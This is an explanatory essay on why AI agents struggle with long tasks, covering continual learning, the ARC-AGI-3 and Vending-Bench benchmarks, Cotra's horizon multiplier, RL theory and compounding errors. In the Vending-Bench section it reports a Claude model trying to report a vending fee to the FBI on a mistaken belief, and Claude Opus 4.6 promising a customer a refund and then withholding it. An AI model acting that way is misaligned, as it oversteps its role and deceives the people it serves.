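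Gradual lengthening also works less well when the delay comes from waiting for real-world results. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and each training step has to wait until they finish. The wait is short for software, which a program can write and test in hours. But if a result takes a month to arrive, the 200 steps that Motwani and colleagues used at each length would take nearly 17 years. Running more attempts in parallel makes each step more informative but no faster. For work like opening a second shop, the optimists therefore have to rely on skills carrying over from tasks with quick results to tasks with slow ones. The transfer from school maths to logic puzzles shows that skills can carry over to a different subject, but both kinds of task gave a result as soon as the model finished writing.

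## The case that agents must learn while they work

A new shop manager orders badly in the first week and well by the sixth month, after learning which supplier is always late and which customers want rye bread. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while it works, so apart from any notes it finds, it starts the sixth month as it started the first week. According to a third view of long-horizon work, systems that pass hard exams still can't hold down a job because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning as they work.

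### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) came to this view by trying to use language models in his own business. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though they are short and done entirely in language. The bigger problem was that the models didn't improve. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad at first and became good only after he had rewritten about four paragraphs of them. At the end of the session, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style. His human editors, in contrast, had become very good by noticing small things over many months.

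He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes, which wouldn't produce a saxophonist however good the notes were. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker.

AI companies now pay for large numbers of training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. In December 2025, Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, put a dilemma to people who regard this as a sign that AGI is near:

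1. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in building these skills in beforehand.
2. If they won't, AGI is not close, because every job needs skills that nobody can build in beforehand.

Patel's example of such a skill is a biologist's ability to look at a slide and decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel replies that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task they do. He argues that it wouldn't be worth building one for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

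The first half of the dilemma is weaker. People who learn well on the job still benefit from school, and a company can teach a model a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. A company might also train a model to use spreadsheets because customers will pay for that this year, even if it expects models to learn such skills for themselves in three years. Its spending on that training is therefore weak evidence of how near it thinks AGI is.

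The second half depends on how far current methods are from learning on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the June essay that the gap is one of degree. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle, because in mid-2025 agents did worse at programming than people who had three hours for the task, which is too little time to learn a job.

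Others expect AI to find the missing method by speeding up research. Patel finds it very implausible that a system that lacks a child's ability to learn will discover how to build one that has it. A reader of his December essay answered that AI only has to make the usual research process faster, which might cut the remaining 5 to 15 years to between 1 and 3. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. METR's estimate for Anthropic was that scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. If the same speedup applied to this problem, Patel's 5 to 10 years would fall to about 3 to 5. Nobody knows whether it would apply, and experiments that test learning over months are slow to run.

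### Sutton and Karpathy

Richard Sutton, who developed many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with Patel, he said that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A worker becomes useful by learning about one small part of it, such as what a particular client likes. Sutton thinks this knowledge should go into the agent's weights. He also thinks language models are the wrong place to start because they have no goal. They learn what a person would say, and nothing in that training makes one reply right and another wrong.

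This last point fits text prediction better than it fits current models, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a goal, such as producing a correct proof. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the world by observing them.

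Patel asked how an agent could learn from a start-up that pays off after ten years. Sutton's solution is a value function, a running estimate of the final outcome. Suppose a shop owner expects a second shop to earn 20,000 pounds a year. The landlord then agrees to a lower rent, and the owner's estimate rises to 26,000. The owner can treat the increase of 6,000 as a reward for the negotiation that same day. This is called bootstrapping. It relies on a sensible initial estimate, and because each estimate is updated from later ones, errors can build up over long chains. Sutton adds that the agent doesn't learn only from rewards. The owner learns something about the street from every customer who walks in, long before the annual profit is known.

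Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that agents lacked several things, including continual learning, general intelligence and the ability to use a computer well. He thought it would take about a decade to work through them all, but admitted that this figure was mostly intuition.

Karpathy compares a model's context, the text it has in front of it, to working memory, and its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel calculated the difference for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights store about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, or 35 million times as much. People seem to move experience from working memory to long-term memory, and Karpathy suspects that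 much of this happens during sleep. Language models have no such stage, but they might get one if a program went over the day's events, generated practice material from them and used it to train a small set of extra weights for each user.

### Long contexts, written notes and retraining

Agents already have other ways to carry experience forward, each of which can partly replace continual learning. Chen and colleagues distinguish between information that a system keeps word for word in its context, information it fetches from an outside store, and information it holds in its weights.

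| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | exact words and results from the current session | everything, once the session ends or the input is full |
| Written notes | facts and reasons that someone thought to record | skills that are hard to put into words, and details that seemed unimportant |
| Periodic retraining | patterns that many users have in common | most of what is peculiar to one workplace, and anything since the last update |

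**A long context** preserves the most detail, and it explains why the model in Patel's essay sessions improved after four paragraphs. But keeping a whole job in context takes a lot of memory. An agent that handles 100,000 tokens a day will have read 25 million after 250 working days. At 320 kilobytes per token, they would take up 8 terabytes, more than 50 times as much as the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer designs need fewer resources because the model attends to only part of the text. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, describes another limit in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. More context changes the model's state, but not the rule by which the model responds to that state. If training never taught the model to use a certain kind of experience, adding more of it to the context may not help.

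**Written notes** can last for years, and a company can read them, correct them and give them to a thousand agents at once. They work best for knowledge that was already in words. Patel found that even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that. It is less clear what note would teach an agent to tell a macrophage from a similar-looking cell. The biologist could save a few hundred labelled pictures, but the agent would have to learn from them again each time it started work.

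**Periodic retraining** does change the weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects data from many users of its autocomplete tool and updates the model on all of it together. Javed considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want something else.

A company can't simply retrain the model on one user's data, because training on something new damages what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model forecasts bread sales in 100 shops by multiplying the number of visitors by a single weight. In 99 of them, each visitor buys two loaves, so the weight is 2. In the hundredth, each buys three. Training on the new shop alone moves the weight to 3 and makes the other 99 forecasts 50% too high. Training on all 100 together moves it to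 2.01, which keeps the old forecasts accurate but barely improves the new one. A large network has enough weights to forecast sales correctly for every shop, if training changes the right ones.

Sutton believes that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate, which the system would learn. Most of the rates would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. His group's continual backpropagation algorithm also keeps adding fresh units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Javed says one can't add these methods to an existing language model, since the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, and hope to combine the methods within a couple of years. The methods may work, but they have yet to show this in a network the size of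 a language model.

Better continual learning wouldn't remove the feedback delay. If it takes a year to discover that signing a lease was a mistake, an agent that updates its weights every evening still has to wait a year to find out. But it would learn from the hundreds of small observations it makes during that year, which an agent with fixed weights can only write down.

### Games without instructions

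ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games, tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the agent could learn from earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on general knowledge.

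Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it without help. People can generally finish a game within 20 minutes. Their results also set the standard for scoring. For each level that the agent completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number a typical person took. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and uses the person in the middle, or just below the middle if their number is even. If the person needed 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Agents get a little extra credit for beating the person, up to a limit. Thinking costs nothing, since only actions in the game count.

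Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test companies' models. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries its history from turn to turn. If Astra completed every level with the same efficiency, it took about 26% more actions than the human standard. It may instead have matched people on most levels and failed some.

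Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The weights were the same, so the difference of 37 percentage points must come from the software and how the model used it. Astra could evidently work out the rules of these games, but it made poorer use of what it had found out with the standard harness. This is strong evidence that poor memory management causes some failures that look like an inability to learn, and engineers can fix those without changing how the model learns.

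The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It has reason to be careful about harnesses. In early tests, a harness written by researchers who had seen a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The researchers had built their own understanding of some games into the harness. General tools for managing context are less open to this objection, and the foundation expected companies to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their products, as they had with chain-of-thought reasoning.

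The models' scores may also reflect earlier practice on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that companies' models had trained heavily, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' numbering of colours without being told about it. If developers also trained later models on thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3, part of the rise since March comes from the skills Patel describes, which are built in beforehand. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to limit this. Even so, a 20-minute game can't show whether an agent would still be learning after six months.

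### Running a vending machine and playing Pokémon

Vending-Bench covers a longer period. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business settings, published it in February 2025. An agent receives $500 and a simulated vending machine, for which it pays $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. In the main tests, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of a history that could exceed 20 million, so it had to rely on notes and a database for anything older.

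Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went wrong. In one run, Claude wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause, and a longer context alone would not have prevented them.

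Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 5,500 dollars in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around 63,000 dollars. Models had become much better at keeping a business going for a year with their weights fixed during the run, but they were still far from running it well. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, which saves money in a simulation where the shop's reputation suffers no lasting damage.

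Pokémon games take a person some 25 to 30 hours and reward players who remember where they have been. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes how the model finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 using an independent developer's harness. The first run took 813 hours and the second about 406. The developer improved the harness between the runs, so much of the learning was the developer's rather than the model's.

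The report also shows why a long context is an imperfect substitute for learning. Gemini could accept more than a million tokens, but once its history grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. At one point it spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later version of the game. The mistake came from its training, and the evidence in its context took a long time to correct it.

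### Whether context and notes could be enough

The main reply to Patel and Sutton is that an agent may not need to change its weights to learn while it works. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it stays fixed. The reader who answered Patel's December essay suggested how models might be trained for this. Training on text gave them a general understanding of the world that nobody had programmed in, and training in enough different environments might similarly give them a general ability to enter a new situation, work out how it functions and keep good notes. Building in skills beforehand would then be what enables models to learn on the job, and Patel's dilemma would no longer hold.

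Astra's 99.9% is the best evidence for this reply, because the model had to discover each game's rules during play while its weights stayed fixed. Progress on Vending-Bench 2 supports it less directly, since a model that starts with better business sense can earn more without learning anything during the year. Karpathy was unconvinced when Patel put a similar idea to him. He pointed out that a model always restarts from the same place when its context is empty, whereas people seem to move what they have learned into long-term memory.

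The same reader suggested that a large group of agents could also learn together. The group would identify skills its members lacked, build training environments for them and update the shared model. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies working at once would learn it ten times as fast as a person. This could work well for bookkeeping, which thousands of firms do in similar ways. It would be less useful to a biologist who prepares slides in an unusual way. Patel expects the millionth copy to discover little that the others missed, and adding copies wouldn't shorten the wait for a result that takes a year to arrive.

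None of these tests directly measures improvement on the job. To measure it, researchers would have to give an agent comparable tasks in its first and sixth months and compare its progress with a new employee's. Patel's own test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025, he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn this well in any white-collar job by 2032.

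## Whether the cost of training grows with the horizon

In her 2020 forecast of AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the computation needed to train a model grows in proportion to its effective horizon length, the average amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. On that assumption, a model that gets feedback after a month takes 2.6 million times as much computation to train as one that gets it after a second. In later theorems and experiments, the amount of practice a program needs may hardly change with the horizon, grow in proportion to it or grow exponentially, depending on what the program can observe, how often it gets a reward and what knowledge it starts with.

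### Cotra's multiplier

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She multiplied three numbers:

training computation = F × H × KP^α

The result is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. F is the number of these the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person has in one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of horizons the model must train on, which grows with its number of parameters, P. The constants K and α come from experiments on smaller models. Her central estimates were about 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P, which is slightly fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

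Cotra considered every value of H from one subjective second to several years plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training computation ran from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP depending on H. The formula shows where the range comes from. Suppose the model needs 10¹⁵ horizons, which gives the lower figure when each lasts a second:

| Effective horizon length | Multiplier | Training computation |
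|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 8.6 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 1 month | 2.6 million | 2.6 × 10³⁷ FLOP |
| 1 year | 32 million | 3.2 × 10³⁸ FLOP |

If the computation developers could afford doubled every year, lengthening the horizon from a second to a month would delay the model by about 21 years.

Cotra thought that some useful work needs only a short horizon. The result of a customer service call is known within minutes, and she guessed that the effective horizon for a model answering such calls would be shorter still. Much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, which it can practise one word at a time, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She thought it likely that models trained on such short problems could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work.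 She still took long horizons seriously because having a transformative impact may require abilities that natural selection tuned over generations, each lasting years.

The multiplier also counts experience that a computer may be able to speed up. Cotra expected that a model with a long horizon would have to run thousands of times a second, because otherwise training would take too long. That would require a simulator, which a real shop doesn't have.

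### Theorems in which the horizon hardly matters

Until 2020, theorists had some reason to think that longer tasks must require more training. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that, for any learning method, the number of episodes (complete attempts) needed grows at least as some power of the horizon. Every method with a known guarantee was consistent with the conjecture.

Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They found a method for which the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. That logarithm triples when the horizon grows from 100 steps to a million.

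This works because a longer episode also contains more experience. If customers follow the same rules every day, an owner sees ten times as many examples of their behaviour in 1,000 days as in 100. Once the owner knows the rules, they can calculate the best plan. The number of episodes therefore needn't grow with the horizon, but the total number of days still does. A thousand episodes of 10,000 days contain a hundred times as much practice as a thousand episodes of 100 days.

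The proof also caps the total reward of an episode at 1, however long it lasts. In the shop example, each day's either-or choice raises or lowers the total by 10 pounds, so the year's total can range over 7,300 pounds. A learner that must come within 1% of the range is allowed to lose 73 pounds over one year and 730 over ten. Without the cap, requiring the same precision in pounds would make longer tasks harder simply because more money was at stake.

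Wang and colleagues' method needed an impractical amount of computation, because it had to compare an enormous set of policies. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2021), Zhang, Ji and Du gave a practical one for small problems. With S situations and A actions, it comes within ε of the best possible result after roughly

SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes

if one leaves out constants and logarithms. The horizon appears only in the logarithms. For problems with a single decision, such as choosing an advertisement, no method can do much better than the first term. So when the second term is small, a long task needs few more attempts than a one-step task.

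For 100 situations, 10 actions and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 1.1 million episodes. For the shop with 50 products and 10⁵⁰ situations, it gives more than 10¹⁰⁰, so the guarantee is useless there. Problems of that size need a large neural network, but the theorems don't cover such networks and give no estimate of how much practice one would need.

The theorems also assume that the learner can see which situation it is in. In the 20-choice lock that gives no sign of progress, a program can't see whether its earlier choices were right, so it has to treat every sequence of choices as a separate situation. The lock then has about two million situations instead of a few dozen, so the million or so tries a program needs to open it don't contradict the theorems. If the lock clicked at each mistake, the theorems would apply with a small S.

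Another assumption is that the rules stay the same at every step. If each day had its own rules, the owner would have to learn 365 sets of them, and the number of episodes needed would grow in proportion to the horizon, as it did for the owner who needed 364 years of records.

The theorems therefore show that not every learner needs more attempts as the horizon grows. But the learners in these theorems explore systematically, trying actions whose results are still uncertain. Language models learn by policy gradients, which do not explore in this way.

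### Measuring the cost of sorting out credit

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measured how much training a policy-gradient method needs when only the horizon varies. At each step, the program sees a random handwritten digit, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answers do not affect which digit comes next.

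The researchers then made this easy task artificially long. They had the program credit each answer with the rewards for later answers too, using a discount factor of

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon. With h = 1 the factor is zero, so each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, it is about 0.992, and each answer also gets credit for a long run of later ones that it didn't influence.

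In their analysis, the noise in the policy gradient has two parts. One comes from the task itself and stays the same at every horizon. The other comes from giving credit to the wrong answers, and is roughly proportional to h. Since a program can offset noise by averaging over proportionally more samples, the number it needs should be

samples = a + b × h

Suppose a is 1 million and b is 1,000. Training then takes 1.1 million samples at a horizon of 100 steps and 11 million at 10,000 steps, so making the horizon 100 times longer takes only 10 times as many samples. Making it 100 times longer again, at a million steps, takes about 1 billion samples. That is 91 times as many as at 10,000 steps, so the growth is nearly proportional by then.

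This formula fitted the measurements well when Hilton and colleagues counted the samples needed to reach 99% accuracy. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the program needed fewer samples as the horizon grew, which they attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

The result supports Cotra's assumption for horizons long enough that the term *a* is negligible, and suggests that the assumption overstates the computation needed for shorter ones. Hilton and colleagues couldn't say whether any realistic task has a horizon that long. They also concluded that a longer horizon mostly raises the computation needed by the same factor at every model size, so its effect doesn't keep growing as models get larger. This was harder to measure because, at the longer horizons, training stopped before the larger networks had finished learning.

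To use computation efficiently, a network playing one-against-one Dota 2 had to train about 2,000 times as long as a network of the same size identifying digits with h = 1. Hilton and colleagues suspect that feedback delay explains part of the gap, though the two tasks differ in many other ways. They also suggest that the delay that matters may grow during training, as a program masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those whose results come later.

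The digit task involves no exploration, and it always gives the program some reward. When a program is rewarded only for complete success, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, as Motwani and colleagues found in their model of chained problems. They also prove that gradually lengthening the chain, which avoids this growth, is equivalent to giving a reward at every step. Adding ten steps to a task may therefore require 10,000 extra samples under the invented numbers above, or multiply the number of samples by 1,000 if each step is a coin toss and only the final result counts. In a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang likewise warns against any multiplier based on the horizon alone. The noise also depends on the baseline, which attempts the model happens to make, and how the pushes from its different actions combine.

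### How much of the learning has to be slow

The research organisation Epoch examined whether forecasters could use Cotra's multiplier. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years. According to Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, the second task's horizon is therefore up to 100 million times as long, and the multiplier would increase the compute needed to learn it by the same factor.

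Epoch thinks this greatly overestimates the cost, because nobody has to learn to run a company only by running companies and waiting for the results. A model can learn most of what it needs from tasks with quick feedback and then train on a small amount of slow experience. Language models are already trained in a similar way, first to predict text, which has a horizon of one token, and then with reinforcement learning, which has a longer one. Epoch suggests estimating the cost of each phase separately.

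Suppose a program that will run a shop needs a billion one-second lessons in language and arithmetic, a million one-hour lessons in tasks such as dealing with a supplier, and 100 lessons that each last a year. Together they take about 250 years of experience. If each lesson lasted a year, the total would be about a billion years. The yearlong lessons would take only one calendar year if 100 shops provided them at the same time.

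The total depends heavily on the number of slow lessons. If there were a million instead of 100, the program would need a million years of experience.

Nobody knows how to divide a real job into lessons like this, as Epoch's researcher admits in the discussion below the post. The multiplier is also hard to measure directly, since even well-resourced teams have made mistakes in working out how training needs scale. The researcher therefore tentatively concludes that the formula can't give useful estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI. If forecasters keep using it, they should consider a wide range of horizons and perhaps lean towards the shorter ones, because developers have so far often turned long problems into short ones.

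Hilton and colleagues' comparison with people also suggests that earlier knowledge greatly reduces the practice needed. They crudely estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play one-against-one Dota 2 as well as their program would after 5 billion steps, which is 100 to 1,000 times less practice. The program started with no earlier knowledge, and they expect the gap to be smaller for models that have already had useful training.

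Google DeepMind's study of October 2026 shows how well researchers can now predict the results of reinforcement learning within one game. Zheng and colleagues trained many small networks on Craftax, where this work produced their record score, and on the spaceship game Starpilot. They compared two programs by having both play the same set of games and counting the higher score as a win. In Craftax, ten times as much computation produced a program that would win about 78% of these comparisons against the one trained with less. The best way to use the extra computation was to make the network about 2.7 times as large and give it about 3.7 times as much practice.

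This pattern held well enough to predict results with ten times the computation used to find it. For still larger runs, the predictions overestimated the share of wins by about 11 percentage points in both games.

The study can't confirm or refute Cotra's multiplier, because the discount factor stayed at 0.999 and the researchers didn't compare longer and shorter versions of a game. Its results do give reason to doubt that one multiplier could fit every task. In Craftax, one reward interfered with learning to earn another, and for a while the best network size shrank as computation increased. Zheng and colleagues argue that a single scaling law may not hold across all environments.

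### The same puzzle with more empty cells

For language models, *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built to differ only in the number of actions they require, with the same rules and kind of reasoning. In Sudoku, for example, the model fills in a nine-by-nine grid, and the number of empty cells sets the horizon. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's *horizon length*, an index entry on the study.

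Lengthening the task alone made training unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes steady improvement on shorter puzzles and a sudden collapse on longer ones, which had 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the familiar difficulties of exploration and credit assignment.

This is better evidence about the horizon than a comparison of two unrelated tasks, because a harder kind of reasoning can't explain the collapse. The collapse is also a more serious problem than the need for more samples that Hilton and colleagues' formula describes, because longer training would eventually meet that need but may not fix a collapse.

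The researchers then shortened the task without changing the puzzle. They either let the model fill in several cells in one turn, which they call a macro action, or rewarded it for completing part of the grid, such as one three-by-three box. Training became stable and the models solved more puzzles. Letting the model choose how many cells to fill at once worked better than fixing the number. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that both changes also helped in the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and in web navigation.

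Models trained in this way on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve longer puzzles, with 45. If that carried over to other work, developers could train on short tasks and avoid much of the cost of long ones. However, WisPaper also reports that the models had trouble with puzzles that needed a technique they hadn't seen in training. Longer projects usually involve new kinds of problems as well as more of the old ones.

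This transfer failed badly in a second experiment. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained the same small model to imitate correct workflows of four actions. The model learned to complete all of them, but it completed 25% of workflows with eight actions and none with 16.

Earlier mistakes only partly explain the model's later ones. Even when given all the correct earlier actions, the model chose correctly for actions after the fourth only 69% of the time in eight-action workflows and 50% in 16-action workflows. It had not learned what to do that far into the work. Training on workflows of the right length improved the results, so the longer tasks were learnable. The experiment used imitation learning, though, rather than reinforcement learning. The longer workflows also gave the model more files and other material to keep track of, so the number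 of actions may not be the only cause of the errors.

Longer puzzles also provide a weaker training signal. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) used Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 actions, with a reward only for solving the whole puzzle, and measured how the average reward varies under small changes to a model's weights. On the longer puzzles, the average reward was much lower and varied less, so it gave less indication of which changes would help. Models trained with GRPO also took a growing number of unnecessary turns. Models trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the shortest solution, but they sampled words less randomly during training than the GRPO models did, which may explain some of the difference.

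Part of the cost of long tasks is this kind of waste. Developers limit the number of turns an agent may take. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that as this limit was raised in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the success rate rose and then levelled off, while the cost of each attempt kept growing.

Their remedy sets the turn limit from the agent's recent successes. If 90% of those took 18 turns or fewer and the margin is four turns, the target is 22. The limit moves part of the way to the target after each round of training. This schedule had the best success rates of those they compared and used up to 25% less text per training step. The method can't shorten a task that needs 60 turns, and it might keep the agent from learning one, since attempts that run out of turns count as failures and only successes can raise the limit.

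### How much a pass or a fail can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a pessimistic estimate by counting information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that when a model trains on long tasks with a pass-or-fail result, it gets less than 1 bit of information for every million tokens it writes. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model passes with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

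−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.81 bits when it passes a quarter of the time, and 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred attempts. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the model therefore can't get more than 1 bit per million tokens. In Thane Ruthenis's example, a model finds a proof once in a million attempts of that length, so a trillion tokens would yield about 21 bits.

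Predicting text gives far more information than a pass-or-fail result. If a model gave the writer's next word a probability of one in eight, seeing that word provides 3 bits, and a million such words provide 3 million bits. When attempts become ten times as long, each bit from a pass-or-fail result takes ten times as many tokens. Ord's argument therefore implies, much like Cotra's formula, that training compute grows in proportion to the length of the attempt.

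The limit is hard to dispute for training that uses only the final result, but it doesn't determine how much training a model needs, because some bits are more useful than others. Many of the 3 million bits record whether a writer chose "big" or "large", which teaches the model little about running a project. A pass on a long task, by contrast, bears directly on the skill the developers want.

A strong starting model also needs fewer bits. If it can already organise a project in 1,024 ways and one of them works, 10 bits are enough in principle to identify that one. A randomly initialised model would first have to learn what a project is. Physical Intelligence's robots improved after hundreds of attempts per task, and the record of which attempts succeeded can't have contained more than a few hundred bits per task. But the robots also learned from human corrections, which carried much more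 information. GRPO gives every token equal credit, so it uses each bit far less efficiently than the ideal example.

Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt. If they check 50 parts of a project separately, the results can carry up to 50 bits, and a customer's written complaint can carry more if the training method uses the text. Ord's figure therefore applies to pass-or-fail tasks, not to long tasks in general. But choosing what to check is difficult. The bakery's four cost estimates each passed inspection while the loaf became unprofitable, so extra bits about the parts may provide little information about the whole.

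When results take a long time to arrive, the number of results limits learning more than the amount of computation does. If it is clear only in December whether a shop's strategy succeeded, that shop provides at most one bit of information a year, and a chain of 10,000 shops provides at most 10,000 bits, however many processors are used. To learn more in a year, the program would have to use daily data such as sales and complaints, and it would need a fairly good idea of what those data imply for the December result.

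## Whether small errors add up until long tasks fail

Every AI system makes some mistakes, and a longer project gives it more chances to make one that ruins the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that this dooms systems that write one token after another. His formula for the chance of success is correct if every error is fatal and errors are independent. Those conditions rarely hold in real work, so only tests of actual models can show how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

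### The formula and its two readings

If each step succeeds with probability 1 − e, independently of the others, and nobody can repair a mistake, then n steps all succeed with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If any wrong step ruins the task, a system that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. In LeCun's version of this argument, each token is a step that has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. He accepted that training can reduce that chance, but argued that because it never reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

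Optimists can use the same formula. At 99.9% per step, success doesn't fall to 37% until about 1,000 steps. The number of steps at which the system succeeds half the time is roughly

n ≈ 0.69 / e

so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a short test, but it takes the system from 69 steps to 138.

Reasoning models show the problem with treating each token as a step. Under the formula, a model could solve 80% of the competition problems on which DeepSeek's R1 writes about 23,000 tokens only if it made no more than one fatal mistake per 100,000 tokens. Reasoning models make mistakes far more often than that, but they go back and correct many of them. So e in the formula has to mean the rate of uncorrected mistakes, which depends on both how often a system makes mistakes and how well it checks its work.

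### Copying an expert for longer

Theorists of imitation learning have a version of the argument in which a mistake needn't ruin everything. They ask how much worse a copied policy does than the expert. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters. If a step can cost at most 1, they proved that the expected loss over T steps is at most

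T²ε

The square appears because an early mistake can take the learner into situations the expert's records don't cover, where it may do badly until the end. Suppose a program runs a shop by copying a shopkeeper's diary, but each day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of departing from it, and earns nothing after its first departure. Over 100 days, it loses half a day's profit on average. Over 1,000 days, which is ten times as long, it loses nearly 50 days' profit, almost a hundred times as much.

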